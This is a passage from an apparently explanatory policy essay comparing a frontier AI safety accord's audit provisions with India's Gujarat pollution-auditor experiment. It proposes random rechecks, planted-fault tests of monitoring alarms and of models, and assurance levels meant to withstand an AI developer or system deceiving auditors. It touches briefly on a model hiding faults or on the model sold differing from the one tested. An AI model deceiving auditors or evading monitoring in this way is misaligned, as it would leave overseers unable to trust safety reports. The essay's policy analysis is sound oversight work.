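| Who receives the report | The regulator | The regulator | A committee of the company's board |
| What the auditor checks against | Legal limits | Legal limits | The company's own controls |

On the first four points, the accord resembles the old Gujarat system, which produced 29 false results in every 100. It is weaker on the last two, because Gujarat required auditors to be certified and changed every three years. Desai wants the accord to add minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of auditors' work. Qualifications and disclosure would help exclude incompetent or compromised firms, but Gujarat's certified auditors falsified readings anyway. Independent review is closer to what changed their behaviour.

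Assigning auditors at random would be difficult with six companies and few qualified auditors, some of whom have worked for the companies or accepted free computing from them. A public body could still choose auditors from a short list after excluding those with conflicts of interest. An AI auditor also needs months to learn how a laboratory works, which is a reason not to assign a new one every year. A single nonrenewable term of perhaps four years would give an auditor time to learn and no reason to please the company in the hope of being rehired.

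A shared fund is easier. Each company could pay a set fee into it, and the fund could pay auditors enough to cover computing as well as staff. An audit priced below the cost of running the tests should be as suspect as a pollution report that cost less than the samples.

A second team could check an audit by rerunning a random fifth of its tests on an exact copy of the audited model, which the developer would keep. An auditor who invented one result would have a 20% chance of having it rechecked. The chance that at least one invented result would be rechecked rises to 49% for three (1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>) and 89% for ten (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>). The American testing centre already has the equipment to do this, but companies would have to agree.

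Planted faults would test an auditor's thoroughness as well as its honesty. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever commissions a report secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector notices. A company's board could have a trusted engineer disable one monitoring alarm on an isolated test system for a week, and the fund could pay more to auditors who found it. Marks and colleagues ran a similar test in which the planted fault was in the model itself. Paying auditors to find planted faults would also partly replace Gujarat's accuracy payments, which depended on knowing the right answer within days.

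The hardest feature of the Gujarat experiment to copy is that the audit reports went to a regulator with the power to act on them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten, so owners had reason to care about what an honest auditor would tell it. Under the accord, the board committee must make sure that the company fixes the problems auditors find, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Directors can hold back a model, but they also have a duty to the company, and a critical report that stays inside the company causes no public embarrassment. Sending a copy to a public body at the same time, as the FRONTIER Act would require, would be a small change to the accord but could have a large effect.

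### Auditing without an agreed standard

Auditors in Gujarat's experiment measured pollution in agreed units, an advantage that no reform of the accord can supply quickly. The legal limit for the most closely studied air pollutant was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and engineers used the same methods to measure the pollutant. When their readings differed widely and always in the same direction, somebody was cheating. The accord calls for companies to monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment", which have no agreed units. If one auditor finds a model's safeguards adequate and a second does not, both may be honest, and a recheck can't show which is right.

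The accord also lets a company choose between an auditor and an evaluator. One company might hire accountants to confirm that its safety team held the required meetings, while another hires hackers to attack its model, and both would meet the accord's terms. Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for approval of the whole system, and that the firm issuing the report may have helped design the controls it is judging.

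Auditors can still check whether a promised test took place before release, who had access to the model's weights, whether an alarm goes off when it should, and whether the model on sale is the one the testers saw. That last check would have been valuable at Boeing. Auditors can't say whether the remaining danger is acceptable until someone decides how much danger to accept.

Standards are developing first for ordinary business products. A new scheme that Desai describes combines a long-established examination of a company's security controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and a large group of co-authors proposed in January 2026 that every audit of a frontier developer carry one of four assurance levels. The lowest level is for a short audit that relies heavily on what the company provides, and the highest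 would require continuous checks that could withstand an attempt to deceive the auditor. Readers could use the level to judge how far to trust a finding, but not whether the company's policy was good.

Until there are better standards, auditors can report measurements without judging whether a company's controls are adequate. A second team can check a finding such as "The alarm detected 17 of 20 planted intrusions", and a critic can dispute it. Under the accord, auditors are asked for something closer to a judgment of adequacy, which is much harder to test.
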